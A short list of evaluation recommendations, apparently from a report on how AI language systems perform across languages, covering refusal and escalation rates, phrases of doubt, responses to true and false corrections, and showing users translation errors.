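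- Record how many answers the system accepts, refuses and sends to a larger model in each language, and how many of the accepted ones are wrong. Hossen and colleagues found that equal access to the larger model did not produce equal accuracy.
- Test phrases of doubt with speakers of each language, and record what they do as well as what they think the phrase means. In the annotations by Terranova and colleagues, the range of probabilities that a reader attached to a phrase was 23 points wide on average in English and 29 in Hindi.
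- Give the model both true and false corrections in each language, since the most stubborn model in Yang and Yeung's experiment would have looked best on false ones alone.
- Show users examples of the model's mistakes in their own language and what those mistakes led to. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, seeing the effects of errors was enough to make people reconsider how far to rely on the translations.
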